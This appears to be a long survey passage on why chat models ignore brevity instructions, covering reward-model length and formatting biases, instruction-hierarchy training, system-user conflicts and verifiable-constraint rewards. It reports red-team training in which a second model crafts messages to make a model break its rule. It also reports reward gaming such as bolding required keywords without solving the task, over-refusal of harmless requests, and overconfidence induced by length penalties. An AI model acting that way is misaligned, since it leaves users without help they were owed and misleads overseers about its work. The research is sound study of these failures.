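The same mechanism applies to the instruction "no bullet points", because judges and reward models also favour formatted replies. Researchers usually detect such features by counting. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for example, counts the characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers in a reply.

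In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed a formatting feature from replies that contained it, then tested which version a judge preferred across 200 pairs per feature. An unbiased judge would choose each version half the time. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with a list about 76% of the time. Five of the six open preference models they tested chose the bold version between 77.5% and 99% of the time.

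A small amount of data was enough to create the bias. After the researchers removed every example with lists from the training data, the reward model preferred lists 51% of the time, which is nearly neutral. Adding pairs in which the version with a list always won, equal to 0.7% of the data, raised that figure to 77.5%. An equally small addition for bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with these reward models used more bold text and more lists than before, although it had already used plenty of both.

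That sensitivity might also help. If a few hundred comparisons can teach a reward model to favour lists everywhere, a modest number might teach it to score them lower when the prompt forbids them. This is harder to learn because the value of a list then depends on the prompt, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test it.

People like formatting less than AI judges do. Soumik showed the five judges pairs with identical content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, the notation for headings, bold text and lists. Four of them strongly favoured markdown, scoring from +0.40 to +0.76 on the scale where 0 is neutral, while GPT-4o scored +0.10. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose markdown 73% to 97% of the time, and two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. With so few pairs, 57% is hard to distinguish from no preference, but the gap between people and most of the judges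 is large. A chat model trained on AI judgements may therefore learn to format far more than its readers want.

In the French votes, where people judged whole answers, bold text had the clearest link with winning. When Zilinskas and colleagues compared formatting features alone, answers with one standard deviation more bold text had 19% higher odds of winning. This fell to 11% after they added length and language to the analysis. Headings had a weaker link with winning, and the link for lists almost disappeared once they included length, because long answers tend to contain lists. The increase in odds linked to bold text was also much smaller in conversations with several turns (7.4%) than in single-turn ones (30.1%). Perhaps bold text helps most when a user glances at one answer and votes, though users who carry on a conversation may also want different things.

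### Whether reward models still favour length

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) report the most direct recent test of length bias in reward models in *One Bias After Another*. For each of a large set of school mathematics problems, they prepared a concise correct solution of about 171 words, an incorrect one of about 184 words, and a verbose correct one of about 477 words, which a model produced by padding the concise version. They measured how often five public reward models scored the correct solution above the incorrect one. Without a length bias, padding should not change that rate.

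| Reward model | Concise correct answer wins | Verbose correct answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The oldest model shows the classic bias toward longer answers. It couldn't tell correct answers from wrong ones at normal length, but it picked the correct answer 84% of the time when padding made that answer longer. The four newer models have the opposite bias. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and the models now penalize verbosity so heavily that they often prefer a wrong answer to a correct but wordy one. This lowers AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy by 25 percentage points.

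On RewardBench 2, a benchmark covering many kinds of request, all five models still gave higher scores to longer replies, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47 for the newer four and 0.61 for DeBERTa. However, these correlations pool replies to different prompts, some of which call for longer answers. Training depends only on score differences between replies to the same prompt, as the odds formula shows. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 replies to each of several hundred general prompts, the average correlation between length and score was only about 0.10 in magnitude.

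The crude preference for length seen in 2023 has largely gone from the best public reward models, at least for mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is less clear whether it has gone from commercial chat models, since the large labs don't publish their reward models. Some newer chat models give shorter answers by default, but others still write 400 words on a contested question. The public reward models give no strong reason to blame this on a simple preference for length. Judges who reward thoroughness would produce the same habit, and so would long examples in supervised fine-tuning.

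### Taking one bias out

Correcting a reward model for length can also push the chat model toward other biases. One reward model in *From Lists to Emojis* had been retrained on data designed to remove several biases, but not formatting biases. Its preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution and demonstrated it in a full training run of a small Llama model (3 billion parameters). They used a Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty for every token. The strongest penalty shortened the average reply from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's expressed confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became a less reliable indicator of whether they were right. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions with free-form answers, fell from 56% to 41%, while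 accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change. The penalty was responsible, since neither confidence nor TriviaQA accuracy changed in runs without it.

The likely mechanism is that hedges take up words. Fein and colleagues found that reward models already penalize expressions of doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" before a correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. A length penalty adds a second incentive for the chat model to drop such phrases. The training run can't show that overconfidence caused the factual errors, and it involved only one small model and one kind of penalty. But a developer who checked only reply length and the multiple-choice test would have judged the run a success.

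Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published attempts to reduce biases in preference training. None reported enough to rule out substitution of one bias for another. Ruling it out would require using the corrected reward to train a model or select replies, then measuring other traits, such as confidence and flattery. The researchers re-tested one published length correction. With all prompts pooled, it cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Within individual prompts, however, the four newer reward models now favoured shorter replies, three of them more strongly than they had favoured either longer or shorter replies before.

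A flat penalty on length also doesn't address the condition in the worked example, because it makes short replies more likely after every prompt, including one that asks for a thorough explanation. Teaching a model to follow "be concise" requires a reward in which the value of length depends on the instruction. Developers can train for that separately with examples that contain length instructions.

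### When the longer answer is better

Part of what looks like length bias is good judgement. Soumik also gave the five AI judges pairs in which the shorter answer was the longer one cut off partway, and they chose the complete answer between 88% and 100% of the time. The test is easy, but even Claude Sonnet 4, which had leaned towards the shorter answer when the extra text was padding, preferred the complete one. Singhal and colleagues also had trouble separating length bias from good judgement when they balanced their web-question data so that longer replies did not win more often. The reward model's correlation with length went from 0.72 to −0.13, but its accuracy at predicting human choices fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Either the reward model had learned little except length, or length had carried real information about which answer was better.

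Length-corrected scoring tries to separate the two. AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares models, reports a win rate corrected in this way, and vote-based rankings use a similar method. It adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A wins) = sigmoid(s_A − s_B + γ × d)

Here s_A and s_B are the general strengths of the two models, d is the difference in length between their replies, and γ is the effect of length on the vote. The analyst estimates the strengths and γ from the votes, then ranks the models by s alone, as if every pair of replies had been equally long. Formatting features can have their own terms.

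On Compar:IA's public leaderboard in July 2026, turning on the correction for length and formatting moved GPT-5.3, one of the more concise models, from 47th place to first, and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th. A developer who chose models or training recipes by the uncorrected ranking would be selecting for long, formatted answers.

If a model wins with longer answers because they are more complete, correcting for length unfairly lowers its score. Zilinskas and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing three versions of the French ranking with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability. For the 38 models that appeared in both, the correlation was 0.72 for the raw votes, 0.70 after correction for formatting, and 0.64 after correction for formatting, length and language together. The difference between the first two is well within the margin of error.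 The results don't support the idea that corrected rankings are closer to ability, although ability on hard tests isn't what readers want from every answer. The researchers say that determining how much of the preference is bias would require varying an answer's presentation while keeping its content fixed.

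## How models are trained to give system instructions weight

For "be concise" to work in a system prompt, a chat model has to learn that system instructions apply to every reply, even when the user doesn't mention length. Training examples teach this only if the system message affects the reply, and in many of them it doesn't. SlimOrca, a public dataset that Mu and colleagues used as their baseline, has generic system messages, one of which calls for "a detailed and long answer". A model can imitate the dataset's replies well while ignoring the system messages, and anything it does learn about length from the message calling for long answers will favor longer replies.

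### From persistence to rank

In 2023, Meta's developers noticed that early versions of Llama 2, an open chat model, stopped following instructions such as "always act as Napoleon" after a few turns. Their remedy, Ghost Attention, changes the training data but not the network's design. They added the instruction to every user message in a conversation and had the model write the replies, so the replies followed it. Then they deleted the instruction from every message except the first and trained the model on the edited conversation. The model learned to reply as if every user message still contained the instruction.

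Ghost Attention teaches a model to keep following an instruction, but not what to do when a later message contradicts it. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI addressed that problem by training a model to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks types of messages. For some examples, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, across messages of different rank and trained the model to fulfill the whole request. Other examples contained conflicting instructions, and the model was trained to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one.

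Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give the original order as system message, user message, then text returned by tools such as a search engine. OpenAI has since added developer messages between system and user. Guo and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, also write the ranking as an explicit rule. Start with B₀, the set of all possible replies, and go through the messages from the highest rank to the lowest. If Cᵢ is the set of replies that message i allows, then

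Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one reply is in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Suppose the developer's message says "at most 100 words" and the user wants the answer in French. The model can follow both instructions, so it should answer in French within 100 words. If the user instead asks for at least 300 words, the model can't follow both and should keep to the developer's limit. With "be concise", someone, or the model, must decide whether the instructions conflict before the ranking of developer above user can be applied. A user who writes "explain this in full" may or may not be contradicting the developer, since a tightly written explanation of 400 words could count as both full and concise.

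### Training on real system prompts

OpenAI published little about its 2024 training data. Mu and colleagues built an open alternative, RealGuardrails, from system prompts that people had written for assistants on OpenAI's GPT Store, where users publish custom versions of ChatGPT, and on HuggingChat, a similar service. After filtering, they had 1,850 prompts for training and held out 14 for testing. For each training prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote about five user messages that fit the prompt's rules and about five that conflicted with them, for a total of 18,497 messages.

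The researchers used GPT-4o's replies to these messages as examples to imitate. For preference training, they paired about 10,000 of the replies with worse ones from Mistral 7B, a small model that breaks system instructions more often. They added about 20,000 pairs from other sources, and in half of these, the rejected reply answered the same user message but followed a different system prompt.

Pairs of that last kind can teach a model that whether a trait such as length is desirable depends on the system prompt, because the same short answer could be preferred under "be concise" and rejected under "be thorough". The researchers' own pairs covered many kinds of personas and preferences.

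The test has two parts. In 239 handwritten cases, the user's message either fits the system prompt or plainly conflicts with it, without tricks. About half also have a list of banned words in the system prompt. In 504 distractor cases, the context contains 5, 10 or 20 worked examples of an unrelated task, such as translation, meant to draw the model into continuing that task. GPT-4o judged whether each reply passed, and it agreed with the researchers on 94% of a sample of 134 replies.

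| Model and further training | Handwritten | Distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, generic examples | 38.9% | 21.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, realistic examples | 46.0% | 24.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, realistic examples and preference pairs | 64.9% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, as released | 47.3% | 61.9% |
| The same, realistic examples | 50.6% | 29.2% |
| The same, preference pairs only | 72.0% | 83.3% |
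| The same, both | 66.9% | 81.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.3% | 54.6% |
| o3-mini | 83.3% | 81.5% |

The first three rows start from a base model, and the next four from a model that Meta had already trained for chat. In both groups, training on the preference pairs produced most of the improvement. Imitation alone helped the base model a little, but it cut the chat model's score on distractors by more than half, perhaps because it undid some of Meta's preference training. Models seem to learn to follow a system prompt mainly by seeing what counts as a violation. General knowledge declined only slightly. The chat model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 68% to 66% after both stages.

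GPT-4o wrote the preferred replies and graded the test, so some of the gain may come from the trained model writing more like GPT-4o. The test prompts also come from the same two websites as the training prompts. The same training raised scores on a test that a program scores, described below, so GPT-4o's grading can't explain all of the improvement.

It is less certain that any of this applies to "be concise", because Mu and colleagues studied only rules with a clear pass or fail. They counted an instruction to answer only in English but not one to be humorous, and they discarded prompts that contained no pass-or-fail rule. They also told the judge to "give leniency to exact wording and style". GPT-4o was given the whole system prompt, including any requests for brevity, when it wrote the preferred replies. The trained models may therefore have learned to follow such requests to some extent,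 but the scores don't measure this.

Mu and colleagues also tried changing the network itself. They used instructional segment embeddings, which add a learned signal to each token to identify the role of its message, so the model doesn't have to rely on the markers alone. For Llama 3 8B trained on realistic examples, this raised the handwritten score from 46.0% to 50.6% and the distractor score from 24.6% to 31.2%, but lowered the score on the program-scored test by about four points. Across the base models, the technique tended to help a little and sometimes lowered scores. The preference pairs helped far more on both parts of RealGuardrails.

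### The same instruction in another slot

A model that ignores "at most 100 words" in a system prompt may be unable to keep to the limit, or it may be able to but give the system message too little weight. System-IFEval distinguishes between these two explanations. Mu and colleagues made it by moving constraints in IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions, from the user message to the system message. For example, the user message asks for a résumé for a school leaver, and the system message requires at least 12 placeholders in square brackets. None of the tasks contradict the constraints.

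The researchers had GPT-4o separate the constraints from the task, then ran every case twice, once with the constraints in the system message and once with them at the start of the user message, directly before the task. The two inputs have the same wording and order, so they differ in little more than the role markers. The scores below are the percentage of cases where a reply met every constraint.

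| Model | Constraints in system message | Constraints in user message | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 87.9% | 92.1% | −4.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86.0% | 86.4% | −0.4 |
| GPT-4o | 78.1% | 84.3% | −6.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 77.0% | 79.4% | −2.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 72.8% | 83.8% | −11.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 66.6% | 77.9% | −11.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, generic examples | 50.9% | 53.4% | −2.5 |
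| Llama 3 8B, realistic examples | 59.6% | 56.0% | +3.6 |

All six commercial and ready-made chat models did worse when the constraints moved from the user message to the system message, although the difference for Gemini was negligible. Llama 3.1 8B passed 77.9% of cases with the constraints in the user message and 66.6% with them in the system message, so it must have failed at least one in seven of the cases it had passed before. It had followed the same words in the user message, and the user had asked for nothing that conflicted with them, so these failures show that the model gave the constraints less weight in the system message.

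The last two rows show the effect of training on realistic examples, which raised the score by 8.7 points when the constraints were in the system message but by only 2.6 points when they were in the user message. If following instructions were a single skill, the two scores should have risen by similar amounts. Mu and colleagues conclude that models don't automatically learn to follow system messages precisely and may need separate training for it. They suspect that Google gave Gemini more of this training, but Google hasn't published the details. DeepSeek may have done the opposite. The published chat template for its R1 model puts the system message before the conversation with no marker to identify it, which the researchers read as a sign of low priority.

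The preference pairs helped here too. Together with the realistic examples, they raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on the system-message version from 66.2% to 83.8%, this time with a program doing the scoring. Newer models do better. o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, reached 93.8%, and Guo and colleagues report 92% for GPT-5 mini. The weakness has shrunk, but neither figure comes with a score for the user-message version, so we can't tell whether the gap between the slots has closed.

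### When the system and the user disagree

System-IFEval contains no conflicts between system and user messages, but Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested such conflicts in *Control Illusion*. They combined 100 open-ended writing tasks, such as a blog post about a trip to Japan, with six pairs of contradictory constraints. Two pairs concern length (at least 300 words or fewer than 50, and at least 10 sentences or fewer than 5), and the others concern language, capital letters, and the use of certain keywords. The system message contained one constraint, and the user message contained the task and the opposite constraint. They tested each pair both ways, swapping which message contained which constraint, for a total of 1,200 cases.

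| Model | Obeys a constraint given alone | Obeys the system message in a conflict | The same, with added emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 63.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 49.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 20.3% | 32.6% |
| Llama 70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 31.7% |
| Qwen 7B | 86.4% | 10.1% | 11.8% |
| Llama 8B | 80.3% | 6.8% | 10.8% |

The emphasis in the last column was a sentence telling the model to always follow the constraint. It helped every model on these simple prompts, but no model came close to its score without a conflict. Longer and more natural prompts gave similarly poor results. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that scores also drop sharply on IHEval, another benchmark of such conflicts, and that explaining the ranking in the prompt helps little.

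Few replies mentioned the contradiction to the user. The rate was 0.1% for Qwen 7B and 20.3% for Llama 70B, the highest of the models. GPT-4o mentioned it in 12% of replies. Those replies almost never followed the user's constraint instead of the system's, but about half satisfied neither. Geng and colleagues attribute this pattern to OpenAI's hierarchy training, which is consistent with the two OpenAI models' lead in the table.

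Part of the outcome depended on what a constraint asked for, whatever its rank. To measure this, Geng and colleagues put both constraints in the user message, with nothing to say which mattered more, and calculated

constraint bias = (R₁ − R₂) ÷ (R₁ + R₂)

where R₁ is the share of replies that satisfy only the first constraint and R₂ the share that satisfy only the second. A model that wrote at least 10 sentences in 60% of replies and fewer than 5 in 20% would have a bias of 0.5 towards more sentences. Many of the measured biases were larger than that. All six models preferred lowercase to capitals, avoiding keywords to including them, and more sentences to fewer. Their preferences about word count differed, with Llama 8B strongly favouring more than 300 words and Qwen 7B fewer than 50.

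A system prompt that asks for brevity therefore went against the model's existing tendencies in some cases and matched them in others. That could explain why the same instruction seems to work with one model and fail with another, even if both give system messages equal weight. The shared preference for more sentences may partly come from the tasks, since a four-sentence blog post would be odd. The models also followed the instruction hierarchy more reliably when the constraint was a choice between two clear options, such as English or French, than when it required counting.

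Geng and colleagues then tested whether the models respond more to the kinds of authority found in ordinary text. They put both constraints in one user message and attributed one to a higher-ranked source than the other: a chief executive and an intern, a paper in *Nature* and a personal blog, or 90% of experts and a minority. The table shows the share of replies that followed the constraint from the higher-ranked source, counting only replies that satisfied exactly one constraint.

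| Model | System over user | Executive over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

For all three models, every social framing did better than the system role. The researchers suggest that models learn to give weight to authority and consensus from the vast amount of text used in pretraining, whereas they learn the system and user roles only in post-training, so those roles influence them less.

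The experiment is strong evidence that these models favoured the user's message in a conflict, but weaker evidence that they defer to executives and journals. It varied which constraint got the more impressive source, so a model that ignored sources should score about 50%. Attributing a constraint to an executive barely affected Qwen 7B, and Claude followed the intern more often than the executive, which is hard to explain as deference. Only the appeal to a majority clearly pushed all three models in the expected direction. Qwen 7B's score for the system role was far from 50%, at 14.4%, which means it followed the user's constraint about six times as often as the system's. The user's constraint had the advantage of coming last and in the same message as the task, and there was no such advantage when both constraints shared a message.

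### Current training methods

The models in *Control Illusion* date from 2024, and developers now train models much more directly to handle conflicting instructions. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models to reason about how the messages relate before answering. Guo and colleagues describe its data as IFEval constraints in the higher-ranked message, paired with a generated lower-ranked instruction that violates them. They object that some of the constraints are hard to follow even without a conflict, so a failure may reveal little about whether the model respects the ranking, and that the opposing instructions never adapt to the model.

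The tasks in the IH-Challenge dataset are deliberately easy. Each has a high-ranked instruction, such as "include the word 'kiwi'", "output valid JSON" or "no emoji", a short program that checks the reply, and a slot for a lower-ranked message. A second model writes that message to try to make the first model break the rule, and revises it several times after seeing whether each attempt worked. The first model then gets a reward if its reply passes the check. As it improves, the second model has to find better challenges.

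A model could earn much of this reward by refusing whatever looks suspicious. To prevent that, one group of tasks contains harmless requests worded to look forbidden, and the model fails if it refuses them. When Guo and colleagues left this group out, obedience to the higher-ranked message rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%. But the model became worse at serving the lower-ranked message, as its score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%.

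With the full dataset, GPT-5 mini improved on tests it hadn't trained on:

- On System-IFEval it rose from 92% to 96%, which halves the failures.
- It went from 82% to 89% on the handwritten RealGuardrails cases and from 88% to 95% on the distractors.
- On OpenAI's internal conversations with a conflict between developer and user, it rose from 83% to 95%.

The model's ordinary answers became slightly less popular. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model on typical ChatGPT questions fell from 71% to 66%, and a score for how well its style suits users fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Guo and colleagues don't break these figures down, so the declines may have nothing to do with length. Still, they show that training for rank can shift the default style as a side effect, as preference training does.

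In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) looked for gaps in this kind of data. They divide a task into goals (what to do) and constraints (how to do it). For example, "Summarise this paper" is a goal, and "in three bullets" is a constraint. OpenAI's IH-Challenge and HieraSuite, a comparable dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA, include conflicts between two constraints or between a constraint and a goal, but none between two goals.

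The researchers filled the gap with 9,544 contrived examples. In one, the system message tells the model to wrap the user's message in a pair of tags, while the user's message tells it to swap capitals and lowercase letters in the system message. The right reply is the user's message, unaltered, between the tags. Both operations are simple programs, so a computer can produce the right and wrong replies for every pair without a human or AI judge.

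Training two small open models on these pairs with direct preference optimization improved their results on four benchmarks with more realistic conflicts. The measure was performance under conflict divided by performance on the same task without one, to control for general ability. It rose by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma 4 12B. Adding the pairs to part of NVIDIA's data also gave better results than using that part alone, by 18.0 and 10.5 points. Average performance on tasks without a conflict hardly changed.

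Such transfer from toy examples suggests that a model can learn a fairly general rule about which messages outrank others. Chen and colleagues describe the training as teaching the model to treat the higher-ranked message as a function and the lower-ranked one as the data it works on. If the system prompt says "be concise" and a user asks for more detail, a model that learned this too strictly could treat the user's request only as data, when it is an instruction that deserves an answer. In a small fraction of tests, the trained models did better when the messages conflicted than when they didn't, which the researchers take as a sign of excessive defence.

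Guo and colleagues list no single-constraint task that sets a length limit, and they left out every task that a program can't grade objectively. In the conflicts they include, the higher-ranked instruction is always right, so a model gets no practice in judging whether a request for brevity was a firm rule or just a default.

### Which instruction should win

Suppose a developer's system prompt says "be concise", and a user who has received a two-sentence answer about mortgages writes, "Please explain this in full." Companies that train models have published two documents on how they want models to handle such cases, but neither gives an automatic answer.

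OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's description of how its models should behave, assigns every instruction a level of authority. What the user's request can achieve depends on where the brevity came from:

- **A default in the Spec itself.** OpenAI places as many defaults as possible at the lowest level, called guideline. Users can override these without saying so explicitly. A request to talk like a realistic pirate, for example, lifts the guideline against swearing.
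- **The user, earlier in the conversation.** A later message at the same level replaces the earlier one, so the full explanation wins.
- **The developer.** Developer instructions outrank user instructions, so the request for brevity stands if the two really conflict.
- **A system message from OpenAI.** This outranks both the developer and the user.

The Spec also tells the model to consider the intent behind a higher-ranked instruction as well as its wording, which OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls its "letter and spirit". This doesn't automatically help the user, because the instruction overrides any lower-ranked request that conflicts with either one. A developer's 100-word limit would therefore hold even if the developer had meant only to discourage padding. "Be concise" is vaguer and leaves more room. An explanation that covers everything the user asked about without padding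 arguably satisfies both the developer's instruction and the user's request, in which case the model should write it.

Anthropic's approach relies more on interpretation. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) calls developers "operators". Operators can change Claude's defaults, and users can adjust its behaviour further within the limits that operators set. For instance, an operator can prevent users from changing the language of the replies. When an operator's instruction seems to clash with a user's request because the operator didn't foresee the situation, Claude should consider what the operator would most plausibly want.

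In the constitution's example, an operator asks for formal English and a user writes in French. The operator may have cared about formality and not thought about other languages, or may really want English. If the rest of the prompt doesn't settle it, Claude might answer formally in both languages. The same reasoning suggests that a bare "be concise" is usually a default for people who haven't said how much they want to read. Most businesses would presumably be happy for a customer who asks for a full explanation to get one. But if an operator writes "never exceed 100 words, even if the user asks, because replies go out as text messages", the two requests conflict, and Claude should lean towards the operator unless a short answer would, for example, withhold information in a way that damages the user's interests.

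Anthropic's own prompt for Fable 5.1 calls for a high-level summary unless the person asks for depth. A developer who includes the same exception makes it clear that a user's request for detail overrides the instruction to be concise. Without it, a long reply to a user who asked for detail may still be what the model's maker intended, even though a test that only counts words would score it as a failure to follow the instruction.

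OpenAI says, however, that its production models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, and Askell and colleagues say something similar about Claude, so stated intentions don't reliably predict any particular reply. To find out why a model isn't following "be concise", a developer can run the same system prompt on two sets of questions, one in which users ask for detail and one in which they don't mention length. If only the first set gets long answers, the model is treating the instruction as a default that users may change. If both sets get answers as long as they would without the instruction, the model is giving it too little weight. The losses on System-IFEval are of this second kind, because no user in that test asked for anything the system message ruled out.

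## How other stages of chat training strengthen or weaken instruction following

A chat model can give the system prompt plenty of weight and still write too much because something in the user's message triggers a habit from training. Developers assemble post-training data from many batches that teach different things, such as writing code, refusing dangerous requests or solving mathematics problems. Each batch has its own typical wording, layout and answer length. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chunky Post-Training* that models learn accidental links between prompts and responses in these batches along with the intended lessons. If most formally worded prompts come from a coding batch, the model may start to treat formal wording as a request for code.

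### Habits tied to the look of a prompt

The researchers traced such habits in Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which has published the model's training data. One of their examples is the prompt "Explain mergesort in 10 words or less, no code" (mergesort is a method of sorting a list). The reply was long and contained code, breaking both instructions.

To find the source, a language model described every training prompt and reply in ten short phrases each. A tracing program then found the 1,000 reply descriptions closest to what had gone wrong and counted how often each feature appeared in the corresponding prompts. In the mergesort case, the feature "mentions a programming concept" came up 847 times. Naming a sorting method was probably enough to trigger the long, code-filled style of the coding batches.

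Layout alone can also change the length of a reply. Tülu 3's training data includes extraction tasks that have headings such as "Context:" and call for a yes or a no. Murray and colleagues gave 1,500 logic questions the same layout without asking for short answers. Tülu 3 used 70% fewer tokens on average (a length ratio of about 0.3), a bigger cut than "as concise as possible" produced in the picture descriptions. It often answered in one word, and its accuracy dropped by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which had different training data, hardly changed. Tülu 3 also gave shorter answers to questions in Malay than to the same questions in English. The result of a "be concise" test could therefore depend on how the test questions look.

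The researchers also tested these correlations between data and behaviour by changing the data and retraining. Tülu 3 tends to end its answers to two-part maths problems with "I hope it is correct", a phrase that appears in 93% of the matching training examples. Models trained without the phrase never produced it. About 250 examples of the model correcting false claims about inventors also taught it to reject true ones, such as Benjamin Franklin's invention of the lightning rod. Adding examples that accept true claims reduced the error. The full dataset has about 940,000 prompts, so even a tiny share of the data can change how the model behaves.

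Later training doesn't reliably remove such habits. Tülu 3's developers released a copy of the model after each training stage. Preference training and reinforcement learning strengthened some habits and weakened others, but the habits generally survived. They also appeared in all three sizes of the model, up to 405 billion parameters.

Commercial developers don't publish their data, so Murray and colleagues looked for failures by prompting the developers' models. The search starts from a written description of a failure, such as giving unnecessary code, and a large pool of prompt features, such as "the query is in Russian". In each round, a language model writes about 360 prompts, each combining up to five features. The target model answers them, and an AI judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails. The next round is more likely to use features from the prompts that got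 the worst answers.

The search ended with 75 prompts for each model and type of failure. Claude Opus 4.5 gave unneeded code in 32% of them, Gemini 3 in 12% and GPT-5.1 in none. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly contradicted the user in 52%. Asked "Is 5+8=13?", it answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. Because the search keeps the prompts that fail worst, these figures show that such prompts exist but don't measure how often users encounter them. Rewording the prompts lowered the failure rate only slightly, so the failures do not depend much on exact wording.

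When the researchers ran the search again with Anthropic's published system prompts in the context, failures became much rarer but did not disappear. The prompts may directly counteract a bad habit by describing the intended behaviour in detail. They may also help because any extra text makes the input look less like the training examples that taught the habit. In a test on Tülu 3, even unrelated example exchanges placed before the question made the model reject true facts less often.

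A system prompt consisting only of "Be concise." adds just a few tokens and doesn't mention code or any habit that might lengthen the reply. Developers who call Claude without Anthropic's long system prompt probably see more of these habits than people who use the app.

### Rewarding constraints that a program can check

Reinforcement learning can train instruction following more directly. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik et al., 2025) added constraints that a short program can test, such as a maximum number of sentences, to ordinary requests. The model wrote 16 replies to each prompt. A program checked every constraint, and each reply's reward was the weighted sum of the constraints it met.

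It is hard to tell whether a model learns to follow constraints in general or only the ones it practises. IFEval has 25 constraint templates, and many developers train on similar ones. Pyatkin and colleagues therefore built IFBench, which has 58 new constraints, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, leading models at the time, scored below 50% on it.

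The table shows how the training changed an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that had already been through preference training. The training included the IFEval templates but not the IFBench ones. The last column is the score on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares answers to general prompts.

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training only | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
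| Plus constraint rewards | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Plus constraint rewards and a reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The skill carried over to unseen constraints, raising the model's score on them by 19 points, but the model still failed more than half of them. Its general answers also got worse. In one extreme case, the prompt combined a problem about flower prices with requirements to include certain words and highlight some sections. The model repeated the required words in bold and didn't solve the problem.

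The last row shows an attempt to fix this. A reply that earned a reward from the programs got 1 extra point if a reward model scored it above a threshold, and lost half a point otherwise. This restored most of the AlpacaEval score but kept only 4.5 points of the gain on unseen constraints. A developer who wants both good answers and strict instruction following has to balance the two rewards, and these three rows don't show the best balance.

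Models seem to need specific training on length constraints. When Pyatkin and colleagues left one category of constraint out of training at a time, leaving out length or keywords lowered the IFEval score most, while leaving out capitalisation or format hardly changed it. The range of numbers used in training also mattered. In one experiment, a model trained on sentence limits of 20 to 40 and tested on limits of 1 to 20, with similar shifts for other constraints, did worse than a model trained on the test range. Training on a wider range that included the test range worked as well as training on the test range alone, or better.

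If training on "at most 30 sentences" carries over imperfectly to "at most 10 sentences", there is little reason to expect it to teach "be concise". Under a limit of 100 words, a tight answer of 40 words and a padded one of 95 also earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't train the model to prefer the tight one. Pyatkin and colleagues tested only constraints that a program can check, and they acknowledge that many real requests can't be checked this way.

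*VerIF* (2025) gets around this by having a program check what it can and a language model judge the rest. The training data covered length, keywords, format, content and style, but the model also improved on most of the other constraint types in IFEval. Removing the judge lowered the score on CFBench, which tests a broader mix of constraints, from 72 to 59. Removing the program left that score about the same, at 73, but lowered the IFEval score from 84.5 to 76.2. Programs and judges therefore seem to teach partly different things.

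A judge could reward following "be concise" in the same way, but a judge that favours long answers could teach the model that a fairly long reply satisfies the instruction.

### Training for long reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and chat apps often hide this reasoning. "Be concise" normally applies only to the answer. A model can reason for thousands of tokens and then reply in one line, so a slow response or a high token count doesn't mean it ignored the instruction. Researchers disagree about whether learning to reason at length makes a model less likely to follow instructions in its answer.

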